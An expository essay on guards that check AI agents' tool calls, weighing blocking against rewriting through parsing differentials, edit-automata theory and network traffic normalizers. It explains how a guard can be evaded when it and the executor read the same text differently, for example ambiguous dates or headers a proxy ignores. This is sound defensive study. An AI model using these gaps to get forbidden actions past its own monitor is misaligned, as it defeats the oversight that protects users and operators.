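# When Rewriting an Untrusted Agent's Action Is Safer Than Blocking It

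## Blocking, rewriting and two readings of the same text

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model reads a request and any documents the task involves, then writes its chosen action as text: a shell command, a database query, or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with. A separate program called the executor, which may be a shell, browser, server or booking system, acts on that text. Because the agent can make mistakes, and attackers can steer it by planting text in a document, many designers place a third component, the guard, between the model and the executor to inspect each action before it takes effect.

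A guard can block a dangerous action, or it can rewrite the action into a safe one and let that run instead. Rewriting lets the task continue, but it protects only if the executor interprets the rewritten text the same way the guard does.

Recent guards for agents differ in which of these courses they offer. In *Agenra* (2026), a monitor checks each proposed call against rules that the application has installed for the user's task, and it aims to block every call that breaks them, even one that the agent proposes deliberately. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a guard that can allow a call, run it with rewritten values, ask the user, or block it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) has five levels: pass, monitor, verify, modify and block. Its measure of how often a guard catches a forbidden call counts the last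 three alike, so a good score doesn't show whether modifying a call was wiser than blocking it.

### Blocking and four kinds of rewriting

Suppose an agent reserves meeting rooms by sending a date to a booking tool. The company has closed its rooms for April, so the guard must not let any April booking through. The agent sends "03/04/2026".

Blocking an action means refusing it, so the executor receives nothing. The agent gets an error and can try again. "Rewriting" covers four operations that are less alike than the shared name suggests.

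A guard that patches deletes or changes parts of the agent's text and passes on the rest unchanged, as when it replaces the "04" with "05". A guard that rebuilds reads the text into a structure (say, a day, a month and a year), discards the text, and writes new text from the structure alone. The tool still receives characters that the agent chose and arranged after a patch, but after a rebuild it receives the guard's own wording, except where the guard copies a whole value, as it might with the title of the meeting.

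Substituting means dropping the proposed action and running a different one that the designers already know is safe. Here that might mean listing the free rooms in May without booking any. Revising means having a language model, often the agent itself, write a new version of the rejected action. The guard has to check the new version too, because its source is no more trustworthy than the original's.

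### Two parsers, one date

Before a program can act on "03/04/2026", its parser has to decide which number is the day. A parser is the part of a program that turns text or bytes into a structure with a meaning. Serializing turns that structure back into text. A rebuilding guard parses the agent's text and serializes the result. The tool then parses the guard's output with its own parser, usually written by someone other than the guard's author.

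In the example, the guard's parser reads the month first, as Americans do, and gets 4 March. The booking tool's parser reads the day first and gets 3 April. This is a parsing differential, which Momot, Bratus and colleagues defined in 2016 as a failure of two or more components to "interpret input equivalently". It can happen without a bug in either parser, since each follows a common date convention.

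MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the public CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, has a general entry for such conflicts, *CWE-436*, "Interpretation Conflict". According to the entry, they occur mostly in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries that allow, deny or modify traffic based on how they expect the client or server to behave. A guard for an AI agent is also an intermediary of this kind.

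Ameur and colleagues found a similar problem in their own guard, IntentFlow. When they audited its decision logs, they saw that it had compared a list of values as if it were a single string, which let an attacker's address pass if it came at the end of the list. A mail program would treat each address on such a list as a separate recipient. They have since corrected IntentFlow to trace lists item by item.

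IntentFlow also prevents a call from being swapped between approval and execution. Before approving a call, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the call changes. It computes the hash again just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two differ. This would not catch the misread date, because the call containing "03/04/2026" has the same hash both times and the tool would still book April.

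### Where the disagreements come from

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith, 2023) gives the broadest account of what causes parser differentials. It traces the causes of 18 examples involving certificates, web addresses, web requests, e-mail, and the XML, ZIP, JSON and PDF formats. Ali and Smith chose cases whose cause they could establish from public information and limited the number in each category, so the survey shows the range of the problem but is weak evidence of how common each cause is.

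| Cause | The two readers | Where they parted |
|---|---|---|
| Programming bug | Android's signature verifier and its file extractor | The verifier misread a length field, so each located the file's data in a different place |
| Delimiters | Two parts of a 2003 web browser | The part that displayed the address stopped at a character that the part fetching the page read past |
| Stacked formats | Zoom's chat server and the recipient's Zoom program | Malformed characters made one message look like two |
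| Differing canonical forms | A proxy and the web server behind it | The server removed a piece of the address that the proxy had kept |
| Ignored semantics | GitLab's proxy and the server behind it | The proxy ignored a header that changed the type of the request |
| Duplicate keys | Different JSON parsers | Given two entries with one name, they prefer different entries |
| Human readers | A person and a PDF viewer | The person takes a signature to cover changes that somebody made after signing |
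| Unclear specifications | Different e-mail parsers | Some accept an underscore in a host name and others reject it |

The date belongs with the unclear specifications: nothing in "03/04/2026" indicates which convention applies.

Two of these cases involve a component that was itself rewriting, and they failed at different points. GitLab, a service for hosting program code, had set its proxy to rewrite every request of the type PUT before passing it to the server behind. Many web frameworks also let a header override the type given at the start of a request. The server applied this override, but the proxy ignored it. A request with a different type at the start and PUT in the header therefore went through the proxy unmodified, and the server treated it as a PUT. The rewriting rule may have been good, but the proxy never applied it. A guard that rewrites only what it recognizes as dangerous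 still depends on its own reading of the text. In the booking example, a guard that rewrote only April dates would forward "03/04/2026" unchanged if it read the date as March 4.

Zoom's server went further and wrapped each chat text in a new XML message before sending it on. (XML marks the parts of a text with tags.) But it copied malformed characters from the old message into the new one. One XML parser read a broken sequence of bytes as one character and the other read it as three, so when a tag boundary fell inside the sequence, they found different numbers of messages. The fix added a missing check on the character encoding. So a rebuild can fail when the guard copies part of the input without validating it.

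Serializing can also go wrong by itself. For example, the encryption library OpenSSL treated a certificate's numerical identifier with leading zeros as different from the same identifier without them, but omitted the zeros when it printed either one. A program that used the printed versions would treat two different identifiers as the same. Ali and Smith therefore recommend comparing the text that parsers write out as well as the structures they build.

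Proving that the guard and the tool always parse alike would be better still. For context-free grammars, a standard way of describing formats with nested parts, no general procedure can decide whether two grammars accept the same texts. However, a procedure can decide the stricter question of whether they accept the same texts and also give each one the same structure. Ali and Smith think this deserves more work, but they expect it to be messier in practice, because real programs often scatter their parsing through the code. One program they examined used a command-line keyword search instead of a parser. A proof about structure would also not rule out the GitLab flaw, in which the two sides differed over what a header meant.

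Engineers mostly test instead. Differential testing feeds the same input to two or more parsers and looks for different results. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies it to pickle, the format in which Python programs save objects, because a scanner and the program that loads the file may interpret it differently. It also describes web addresses, which have two competing standards that many parsers try to follow at once. One team tested fifteen of these parsers and sorted the discrepancies into seven main pitfalls. These tests can find discrepancies but can't show that none remain.

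### Three ways to handle the date

The simplest guard checks the original text and forwards it unchanged. It parses "03/04/2026" as 4 March and approves it, but the tool parses the same text as 3 April and books that date, which the guard never checked.

A more cautious guard blocks every ambiguous date. This keeps April closed, but a numeric date is ambiguous whenever the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, so the guard refuses 132 dates a year, more than a third of the calendar. It could instead block an ambiguous date only if one of its readings falls in April. It would then allow "05/03/2026", which means either 3 May or 5 March. This reduces the refusals to 22, but it works only if the guard accounts for every reading the tool might use. Under either rule, the guard must detect that a date is ambiguous before it can block it for that reason.

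The third guard rebuilds the date in a canonical form, the single agreed way of writing a given meaning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes one for dates to avoid this ambiguity, with the year first, then the month, then the day. The guard reads the original as 4 March and writes "2026-03-04", so the tool books 4 March. This works even if the guard did not detect that the original was ambiguous.

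Rebuilding the date still requires the two parsers to agree, but only on the texts the guard writes, rather than on every date text an agent might produce. There are 365 such texts for 2026, so an engineer could test them all. If the tool read the last two numbers in the opposite order, it would still place the rebuilt date in April, as it did the original.

None of this shows what the agent meant. If it meant 3 April, the rebuilt action reserves a room for the wrong day without breaking a rule or producing an error message. Blocking the action would at least have alerted the agent that something was wrong.

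Informally, a guard is sound if everything it lets through obeys the safety policy, and transparent if actions that already obey the policy pass with their meaning unchanged. The rebuilding guard is sound so long as the tool reads the canonical form correctly, but it can fail at transparency. Suppose the agent writes "05/03/2026" to mean 5 March, and the tool would read it the same way, but the guard reads it as 3 May and writes "2026-05-03". The guard has moved a permitted booking by two months, and in this case forwarding the original would have served the user better. The guard that blocks every ambiguous date also fails at transparency here, since it rejects a permitted booking, but its failure is visible.

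### How a patch can create what it removes

Patching can also fail without any disagreement between parsers. Suppose a filter meant to keep the word "cat" out of a text goes through it once and deletes each "cat" it finds. In "ccatat", it deletes the second, third and fourth letters and passes on the rest, which spell "cat".

The guard and the reader agree about both texts, but the guard inspected one text and sent another. MITRE's catalogue lists this flaw as *CWE-182*, "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value", with real cases that include filters on file paths and a filter that removed one script tag from inside another. Repeating the deletion until no "cat" remains fixes the toy example. A second pass leaves an empty text, and the process must end because every deletion shortens the text. A guard that blocks any text containing "cat" doesn't have this problem, because it produces no new text.

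MITRE's entry allows programmers either to reject input that does not strictly conform to its specification or to transform it into input that does. It also advises them to decode input and convert it to canonical form before checking it, and to avoid decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can introduce dangerous text after the check.

Checking a patched action again with the guard's own parser is not always enough, because the patch can introduce a difference between how the guard and the tool read the text. Suppose the agent writes "04/04/2026", which the guard and the booking tool both read as 4 April. The guard takes the first number for the month and changes it to "05". It reads the result, "05/04/2026", as 4 May and lets it through, but the booking tool reads it as 5 April.

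## What editing actions adds to stopping them, in theory

The choice between blocking and rewriting is older than AI agents. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) models an untrusted program as a source of actions and places a monitor, the guard, between the program and the machine that runs them, the executor. The guard reads one sequence of actions and writes another. The model can be used to distinguish policies that a guard can enforce only by editing the sequence from those it could enforce just as well by stopping the program.

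### Four kinds of guard

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, worked the model out in full. A run of the program is a finite sequence of actions, written σ. The guard is an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them by a fixed rule as each action arrives. Its current state is its only record of the run so far. The executor receives only the sequence that the guard lets out, written σ′. Four automata differ in what they can do with the next action:

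- A truncation automaton passes the action on or halts the program for good.
- A suppression automaton can also drop the action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can pass actions on, halt the program and add actions of its own, but it can't drop any.
- An edit automaton can do all of these.

A guard that refuses one call and lets the agent try again is closer to a suppression automaton than to a truncation automaton, because the agent keeps running. Patching, rebuilding, substituting and revising all look the same in this model. In each case the guard drops the proposed action and inserts another, which requires an edit automaton.

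### Soundness and transparency

The theory covers policies for which each run can be judged on its own. For such a policy, P(σ) is true if the run σ obeys it. A ban on leaking a secret through public outputs may not qualify, because detecting a leak requires comparing the run with others the program could have made.

Ligatti and colleagues state soundness and transparency formally. Both must hold for every run σ that the program might produce:

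- Soundness: P(σ′) is true.
- Transparency: if P(σ) is true, then σ′ ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ means "is equivalent to", and the designer must define what counts as equivalent in a given system. For example, closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks every action is sound for every policy. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement "effective" if it is both sound and transparent. They also define a stricter standard, "precise" enforcement, which requires the guard to pass on each action of a legal run, unchanged, before it looks at the next one. This is often the right standard for interactive programs, which need an answer to one action before they can take the next.

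Neither requirement constrains what a guard does with an illegal run, except that the result must be legal. A guard that turns a forbidden April booking into a useful May booking scores no better than one that books nothing. In their 2002 paper, Bauer and colleagues did rank guards that accept the same runs by the average number of insertions, deletions and substitutions between input and output, with fewer being better. But that is a poor measure of usefulness, because replacing the April booking with one in the wrong building is a single substitution, just like replacing it with the May booking.

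### What stopping the program can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied guards that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that these guards can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Once a run has broken a safety property, no continuation can repair it. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The guard needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the "file read" state.

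A guard that can only stop the program, however, has no good way to enforce a rule that every program must eventually release the files it opens. A run that has opened a file and not yet released it breaks the rule so far, but its next action may release the file. If the guard lets the program open the file, the program may end without releasing it, but halting the program may cut short a run that would have been legal.

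The ban on April bookings is a safety property, so a guard can enforce it without editing anything. Schneider says in a footnote that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from terminating the program.

Under precise enforcement, editing doesn't help with harder rules either. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if a program can emit any actions in any order, all four automata precisely enforce exactly the safety properties. An AI agent that may propose any call at any time is such a program. When a run begins illegally but could still become legal, the guard has to alter the beginning in case the program ends there. It then can't output the legal continuation with that beginning unchanged.

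Editing does help if the designer knows in advance which runs are possible. In one of the 2003 examples, a program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it. The operator wants to allow only one use. A truncation automaton can halt the program at the second use, but then the resource is never released. A suppression automaton drops the second use and passes on the release.

### What a guard gains by waiting

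Under effective enforcement, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs if an algorithm can tell legal runs from illegal ones. In the proof, the guard holds back every action until the run so far is legal, then releases what it has held. A legal run reaches the executor intact, though late. If the run is illegal, the executor receives only its longest legal beginning.

Suppression and insertion can each enforce some policies that the other can't. Suppose a policy requires an authenticated login, and the system treats an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one as equivalent to the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton can drop the unauthenticated login and lose nothing. An insertion automaton can't simply add an authenticated login, because the program may be about to make its own, and two are not equivalent to one. Insertion works better on a cable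 car where passengers must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. An insertion automaton can show the ticket whenever someone boards without having done so. A suppression automaton could only drop the boarding, which would deny the ride to a passenger who was about to show a ticket.

Some policies need both powers. Ligatti and colleagues describe a market in which anyone who takes some number of apples must pay for that number. Payment may come before or after, but neither half may occur without the other. Here is their edit automaton at work on a short run:

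| Step | Program attempts | Guard passes on | Guard's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | browse | browse | nothing outstanding |
| 2 | pay(3) | nothing | payment for 3 apples held |
| 3 | browse | browse | payment for 3 apples held |
| 4 | take(3) | take(3), pay(3) | nothing outstanding |
| 5 | take(2) | nothing | 2 apples requested, unpaid |
| 6 | browse | a warning | purchase aborted |

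At step 2 the guard can't safely pass the payment on, because the program might stop there and leave a payment without apples. It can't safely halt the program either, because the program may be about to take the apples. Holding the payment avoids both errors. At step 4 the guard releases both halves of the purchase together, in an order that the designers count as equivalent to the original. They also have to assume that browsing doesn't interact with paying, because the browse at step 3 now runs before the payment. The purchase begun at step 5 never reaches the executor.

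The automaton is stricter than the policy as worded. It allows a customer to browse between paying and taking, but it requires payment immediately after taking. A customer who took two apples, browsed and then paid would get the warning too.

### Actions that a guard cannot hold back

A guard can't always hold an action back. Bauer and colleagues noted that it can't stop time, for example. It also can't insert a signed document if it lacks the private key.

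Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built the first of these limits into the theory. They separate actions that a guard can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Their guard can stop the program but can't edit its actions. It can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure by observing the failure, counting the ticks and preventing any login that comes too early. But it can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. After a request and three ticks, the run is still legal, and the guard can't prevent the fourth tick, which would break the rule. Both rules are safety properties in the usual sense, so not every safety property is enforceable.

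An editing guard could enforce the delivery rule if it could make the delivery itself. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore treats the power to suppress an action and the power to insert it as separate. A guard may have both powers over an action, such as opening a file. It may be able to insert a delay but not remove one, or to suppress an e-mail or the decryption of a file but not produce either by itself. For other actions, it may only be able to watch. If the guard can't produce the safe alternative, it can still block the original action, but it can't rewrite it.

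Khoury and Hallé also quote a later warning from Ligatti and colleagues that a guard can't simulate sending an e-mail, wait for the reply, observe what the program does with it and then block the original e-mail. The reply depends on a system outside the guard's control.

### Programs that wait for an answer

The edit automaton also assumes that the program will keep producing actions while the guard holds earlier ones. Ligatti and Reddy dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (2010). The assumption fails for a program that reads an input and prints it. The program has nothing to print until the input arrives, so a guard that holds back the request for input will wait forever for the next action. The apple market would stall in the same way if a customer waited for a receipt before taking the apples.

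In Ligatti and Reddy's replacement, the mandatory results automaton, the guard must respond to each event before it sees the next. When the program requests an action, the guard can send an action to the executor or return a result to the program. It can also change the results the executor returns. For instance, if a program asks to shut down the computer, the guard can first have the executor show a confirmation window, then send the shutdown only after the user clicks OK. Ligatti and Reddy place this automaton between the truncation automaton and the edit automaton in power, because it can edit but can't put off a decision until it has seen later actions. Reddy found in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (2009) that such guards enforce all safety policies and some others. An AI agent that waits for each tool's answer before choosing its next call fits this model better than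 it fits the edit automaton.

A guard could keep the program running by returning an invented result, but the program may then go wrong. Ould-Slimane, Mejri and Adi give an example in *Using Edit Automata for Rewriting-Based Security Enforcement* (2009) of a program that must send a number immediately after increasing it. The number starts at 4. The program adds 1 and sends the result if it is greater than 4. If the guard only pretends to do the addition while it waits to see whether a send follows, the number stays at 4. The test then fails and the program never sends the number, so the guard has broken a legal run. They fix this by rewriting the program beforehand so that it tests what the number would be after the addition.

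### When the guard misreads the action

All these models treat an action as a single symbol, such as pay(3), that has the same meaning for the program, the guard and the executor. Ligatti and colleagues list four situations in which their results may fail: the policy depends on facts hidden from the guard, the guard can't manipulate some actions, the guard can't observe some actions, or the program corrupts the guard. None of these covers a guard that observes every action but misreads one.

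Real guards receive actions as text. Let g(w) be the action the guard reads in a text w, and e(w) the action the executor performs when it receives w. The theorems guarantee that the actions are legal as the guard reads them, but harm depends on what the executor does. If g(w) and e(w) differ (a parsing differential), a guard can meet the formal definition of soundness and still let a forbidden action through.

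Adding a condition repairs the guarantee. If a guard forwards the original text, it is enough that e(w) = g(w) for every text w it approves. A guard that rebuilds the text writes a new text, s(a), for the action a it has read, so it needs e(s(a)) = a for every action a it may write. Transparency still depends on the agent's original text, because e(w) and g(w) must be equivalent whenever the original action was legal.

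### Why no algorithm can check every pair of parsers

No algorithm can tell, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they accept the same texts. The standard proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If an algorithm could compare every pair of grammars, one could use it to solve Turing's problem as follows.

1. Choose a program for a Turing machine, a model computer that changes at most one symbol of its memory at each step. If the program finishes, one can write its run as a complete log, with a snapshot of the machine after every step. If it never finishes, no complete log exists.
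2. Write a grammar that accepts every text except a complete and correct log. To accept a text, this grammar has to find only one flaw, such as a wrong start, a missing end or a symbol that doesn't follow from the previous snapshot. Finding a wrong symbol means matching a position in one snapshot with the same position in the next. Context-free grammars can do this, much as they match opening brackets with closing ones.
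3. Write another grammar that accepts every text without exception.
4. Ask the algorithm whether the two grammars accept the same texts. They do if no complete log exists, which means that the program never finishes. Otherwise it finishes.

Turing's problem has no general solution, so the algorithm cannot exist either. This argument does not apply to the question Ali and Smith favour, which is whether two grammars also give each text the same structure. The two grammars above may accept the same texts but structure them differently, so we could not tell from a "no" whether the program finishes.

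The proof rules out a method that can tell, for every pair of grammars, whether both accept the same texts, but an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular pair does. A search through all texts in order of length will eventually find one that only one of the grammars accepts, if such a text exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

A guard and an executor don't have to agree fully, as long as the guard approves no text that has a forbidden meaning for the executor. But no general algorithm can check this condition for context-free grammars either, because none can tell whether two such grammars have a text in common.

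### Sharing a parser or simplifying the format

The guard and the executor can avoid the problem by running the same version of the same parser, with the same settings, on the same bytes. A bug in the parser then affects both alike, so the guard still judges the action that the executor will perform. Better still, the guard can pass the parsed structure to the executor, so that nothing is parsed twice. Neither option is available if the executor is somebody else's browser or server. A shared parser also doesn't help if the two sides interpret the parsed structure differently, as GitLab's proxy and server did.

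Another solution is a format simple enough for an algorithm to check whether the guard approves any text that the executor would read as a forbidden action. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can recognize dates or a fixed list of commands, but not brackets nested to any depth. Suppose one automaton accepts the texts that the guard approves, and another accepts the texts that the executor would read as forbidden actions. To check for a text that both accept, an engineer can feed them the same symbols and record every pair of states that they reach together. If one has 20 states and the other 30, there are at most 600 pairs, so the search must end. This method requires an executor whose parser can be described as a finite automaton, which rules out many real parsers.

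Basin and colleagues found a similar divide when they studied whether any guard of their kind can enforce a given policy. An algorithm can decide this for policies that a finite automaton can describe, though it may be very slow, but no algorithm can decide it for every policy written as a context-free grammar.

A rebuilding guard can write all its output in the simple format, whatever format the agent used. A blocking guard can get the same protection by refusing every text that isn't already in that format. Either way, the executor reads the same range of texts, so rewriting has no advantage in soundness. Rewriting can still have an advantage in transparency, because the blocking guard also refuses legal actions that the agent wrote in another format.

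## Network filters that rewrite ambiguous packets

Network engineers encountered parsing differentials before the theory of edit automata existed. In the late 1990s, several companies sold intrusion detection systems, which copy network traffic and search the copy for signs of known attacks. These systems can raise an alarm, but the original traffic continues to the receiving computer.

Traffic travels in packets, each with a header containing the sender's and receiver's addresses and some handling instructions. If a packet is too large for part of the route, a router can split it into fragments, each labelled with its position in the original. TCP, the protocol beneath most web pages and e-mail, also divides long messages into numbered segments. The receiving computer reassembles the pieces, and a detector has to reassemble them into the same text to find a phrase that runs across two pieces.

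### Why watching was not enough

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a detector often can't know what text the receiving computer will end up with. Pieces of the text can overlap and contradict each other, and operating systems resolved these conflicts differently. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux let newer data replace it in some overlaps. A detector at the edge of a network can also record a packet that never reaches its destination. Each packet's header contains a time-to-live (TTL), a number that each router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero.

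In tests using a well-known attack on web servers, four popular intrusion detection products all detected the attack in unfragmented packets. None detected it when the packets were fragmented, even when the fragments arrived in order and didn't overlap. Most of these failures came from incomplete programming rather than ambiguity, since the products didn't search reassembled packets at all, and a better program could. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) distinguishes these gaps from harder cases, where the data the receiving computer ends up with depends on its software or on the packets' route. More careful programming can't give the detector that information.

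A detector could at least raise an alarm at every contradiction. Ptacek and Newsham thought this was better than nothing, though the alarm wouldn't identify the attack. Many alarms would also be false, because harmless traffic contains contradictory pieces too.

Handley and colleagues considered other remedies. Running a detector on every computer would remove the guesswork, but it would give up the great advantage of watching a whole site cheaply from a few points. A network detector could consult a catalogue of the site's computers and routes, but it would also need a model of every version of every operating system and application in use. It could also follow all possible readings at once, but each contradiction doubles their number. In the paper's example, eight packets supply two candidates for each of four letters, which makes 16 possible texts.

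### How a normalizer leaves one reading

They proposed a traffic normalizer, a device in the path between the Internet and a site's network. It rewrites incoming packets to remove ambiguities before they reach the detector and the receiving computer. Another group invented the idea at the same time and called it a protocol scrubber. The normalizer is the guard here, and the receiving computer is the executor. The detector still looks for attacks, but it now works from the same packets as the receiving computer.

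Suppose a message of 12 characters arrives in two fragments, and both include characters 6 to 9. (Real fragments start at multiples of eight bytes.)

| | Characters 1–5 | Characters 6–9 | Characters 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fragment to arrive | book | June | |
| Second fragment to arrive | | July | 12 |
| Result if the computer keeps old data | book | June | 12 |
| Result if the computer prefers new data | book | July | 12 |
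| Packet that the normalizer sends | book | June | 12 |

The normalizer holds the first fragment because a flag in its header indicates that more will follow. The second fragment is marked as the last and leaves no gap, so the normalizer can assemble the packet. It has two versions of characters 6 to 9, and its rule in this example is to keep the one that came first. It then sends a single packet containing "book June 12". If that packet is too large for the internal network, the normalizer splits it again, this time without overlaps.

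Keeping "July" would have worked equally well, since the only aim is to leave one version. This is a rebuild, and the receiving computer only has to read a packet without overlaps, as it ordinarily does. The normalizer needs no information about how that computer resolves contradictions.

If the sender meant July, the rewritten packet gives the wrong month. But Handley and colleagues regard contradictory fragments as already broken, and they would accept dropping the whole packet. Blocking would hardly be simpler than rewriting, because a guard has to hold the fragments and compare them to find a contradiction, and by then it has everything it needs to assemble the packet. A guard that refused all fragments would avoid this work but would also stop legitimate packets that a router had split.

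Reassembly determines which characters arrive, but the detector and the receiving computer can still interpret them differently. Web requests, for instance, need their own repair rules.

### What norm drops and what it rewrites

To find other ambiguities, Handley and colleagues went field by field through the packet headers of IP, which carries packets between networks, and of TCP, UDP and ICMP, which run on top of it. For each field they considered how an attacker could exploit its possible values, what a normalizer could do about it, and what legitimate uses this would harm. They identified 73 normalizations, and their program, norm, performed 54 of them.

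They recommended normalizing everything a normalizer can normalize correctly, even where nobody knows of an attack. This can stop attacks the designers never thought of. It also avoids the weakness of GitLab's proxy, which rewrote only the requests it recognized as PUT.

Of the 24 normalizations for IP, 13 drop the packet, 10 rewrite it, and one lets a site admit only chosen protocols. The table gives some examples.

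| Packet | Possible disagreement | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Its header checksum, a number for detecting damage, is wrong | Most systems discard it, but a faulty one might accept it | Drop |
| Its fragment would extend beyond the maximum packet size | Some computers may accept it, and some may crash | Drop |
| It is shorter than its header states | Computers may go by either length or discard it | Drop |
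| It is longer than its header states | Computers may go by either length or discard it | Cut to the stated length |
| A reserved bit that should be 0 is 1 | Some systems discard it and others don't | Set the bit to 0 |
| Its TTL is low | It may expire before it reaches its destination | Raise the TTL |

A normalizer treats the two wrong lengths differently because it can remove surplus bytes but can't supply missing ones. Dropping a packet with the reserved bit set to 1 would be just as safe as clearing the bit, since the standard requires it to be 0. Handley and colleagues chose to clear it in case a later standard gives it a use. Connections that used the new feature would then continue to work without it, whereas dropping their packets would cut them off.

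A low TTL is legal, so a guard that dropped packets with one would block legitimate traffic. If the guard passed them on unchanged, the detector could not tell whether they would reach their destination.

To measure norm's speed, its developers used 100,000 packets recorded on the Internet link of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. With all checks on, norm processed 101,000 packets per second, or 397 megabits per second, on a PC that cost less than $1,000. The test ran entirely in memory, so it left out the work of receiving and sending packets over a network. The developers estimated that a version built into the core of an operating system could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction.

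During that test, norm made 112,308 changes, mostly simple ones such as raising the TTL. Some packets may have needed several changes, so the number of altered packets may be lower. But a guard that blocked every packet norm changed would have refused a large part of an ordinary laboratory's traffic.

They tested individual normalizations by editing recorded traffic to contain the relevant fault, running it through norm and inspecting the result. They then ran the output through norm again to confirm that nothing more changed. This check would catch a patch that creates what it was meant to remove, like the filter that turned "ccatat" into "cat".

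### What normalization costs

Some normalizations damage features that people use. For example, the diagnostic program traceroute sends packets with low TTLs to discover which routers lie along a path, so it stops working when a normalizer raises the TTLs. Raising the TTL can also keep a packet circulating forever if a faulty route loops back through the normalizer. Clearing the flag that forbids routers to split a packet prevents senders from discovering the largest packet size that a route can carry, which may slow their connections. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich left these choices to each site but warned that people tend to undervalue such features and sacrifice them for short-term convenience.

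The normalizer also needs memory to hold fragments until it has the whole packet, and to keep TCP data until the receiver acknowledges it, in case the sender transmits a different version later. Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008) reported that keeping all unacknowledged data takes inordinate amounts of memory on high-speed links. Some normalizers save memory by keeping only a hash of each segment, but these normalizers can't check every retransmission.

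An attacker can try to fill the normalizer's memory with fragments that never form a complete packet. The normalizer can limit the memory used for fragments and discard the oldest when it reaches that limit. This does little harm, because IP doesn't guarantee delivery. Floods of TCP connections are harder to handle. Handley and colleagues proposed that a normalizer under attack should start tracking a connection only when a computer inside the site sends traffic on it. If memory still runs short, the normalizer can drop connections that seem to be making no progress, but an attacker might exploit this to get legitimate connections dropped.

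An overloaded normalizer can drop packets, so the site loses service but keeps its protection, whereas packets that an overloaded detector misses still reach their destination. An attacker who overloads only the normalizer's processor slows the traffic but doesn't get ambiguous packets through. In the hardest test of fragment handling, which split nearly every packet into tiny fragments and shuffled them, norm's rate fell to 41 megabits per second.

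Connections that are already open when the normalizer starts pose another problem. The normalizer has no record of them, and an attacker can keep a connection open until a restart. The earlier TCP scrubber cut off all such connections. Handley and colleagues found a gentler method that relies on the receiving computer's own records:

1. A packet arrives from outside for a connection that the normalizer has no record of.
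2. The normalizer removes the data and turns the packet into a "keep-alive", an empty packet that prompts a reply if the connection is open.
3. If the receiving computer acknowledges it, the normalizer starts tracking the connection. If the computer rejects it or doesn't reply, the normalizer stores nothing.
4. The sender receives no acknowledgement for the missing data and sends it again, as TCP requires.

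This rewrite deletes the whole message, yet does no lasting harm, because the sender will repeat it.

However, the method can't recover everything. Each computer in a connection tells the other how much data it will accept, and the two can agree to multiply that number by a factor. They exchange this factor only once, when the connection opens. A normalizer that missed the exchange can't tell whether the receiving computer will accept a given packet. A normalizer must therefore either save the factors where they survive a restart or prevent all computers from using them, and preventing their use slows fast connections over long distances.

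Some ambiguities remain even if the normalizer has seen the whole connection. TCP lets a sender mark a character as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program may get "robot" or "root", depending on a setting that the packet doesn't reveal. Both readings are valid, so the normalizer can't correctly choose one. But the programs Handley and colleagues knew of kept one setting for the whole connection, so a detector could follow both readings without the number of readings growing.

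### Imitating the receiver instead

Three widely used detectors today, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, mostly try to handle ambiguous traffic themselves. Snort and Suricata let the operator choose reassembly rules for each computer to match its operating system. Zeek uses one set of rules for all computers and can raise an alarm when data overlaps. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) tested all three on nine kinds of overlap and four families of operating system in *Overlapping data in network protocols*. For IPv4, the version of IP that norm handled, Snort reassembled the data differently from the receiving computer in 11% of cases and Suricata in 22%, even with the matching rules selected. Zeek did so in 25%. For TCP, Snort and Suricata each differed from the receiving computer in only one of 36 cases, and Zeek in 11.

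Imitating how the receiving computer handles overlaps is difficult, partly because operating systems change. A second study, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), found 15 distinct behaviours for IPv4 among at most 23 implementations. When the Linux-based system Debian moved from version 8 to version 9, only 44% of the IPv4 test cases kept the same result. Rules for two overlapping pieces often failed to predict what a computer would do with three. A normalizer that reassembles fragments doesn't need to imitate the receiving computer, because its output doesn't depend on that computer's rules for overlaps.

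Some later systems kept the idea. The OpenBSD operating system's packet filter, pf, reassembles fragments. In 2018 its developers tried to protect this code against overload by counting the gaps between fragments, so that pf wouldn't have to search the whole list of fragments each time. But with some sets of three fragments, pf then treated a packet as complete before the last fragment had arrived, and truncated it. Aubard and colleagues discovered the error, and the developers fixed it. The error came from a defence against overload attacks, which Handley, Paxson and Kreibich had expected, and it shows that a guard that rebuilds packets can introduce errors of its own.

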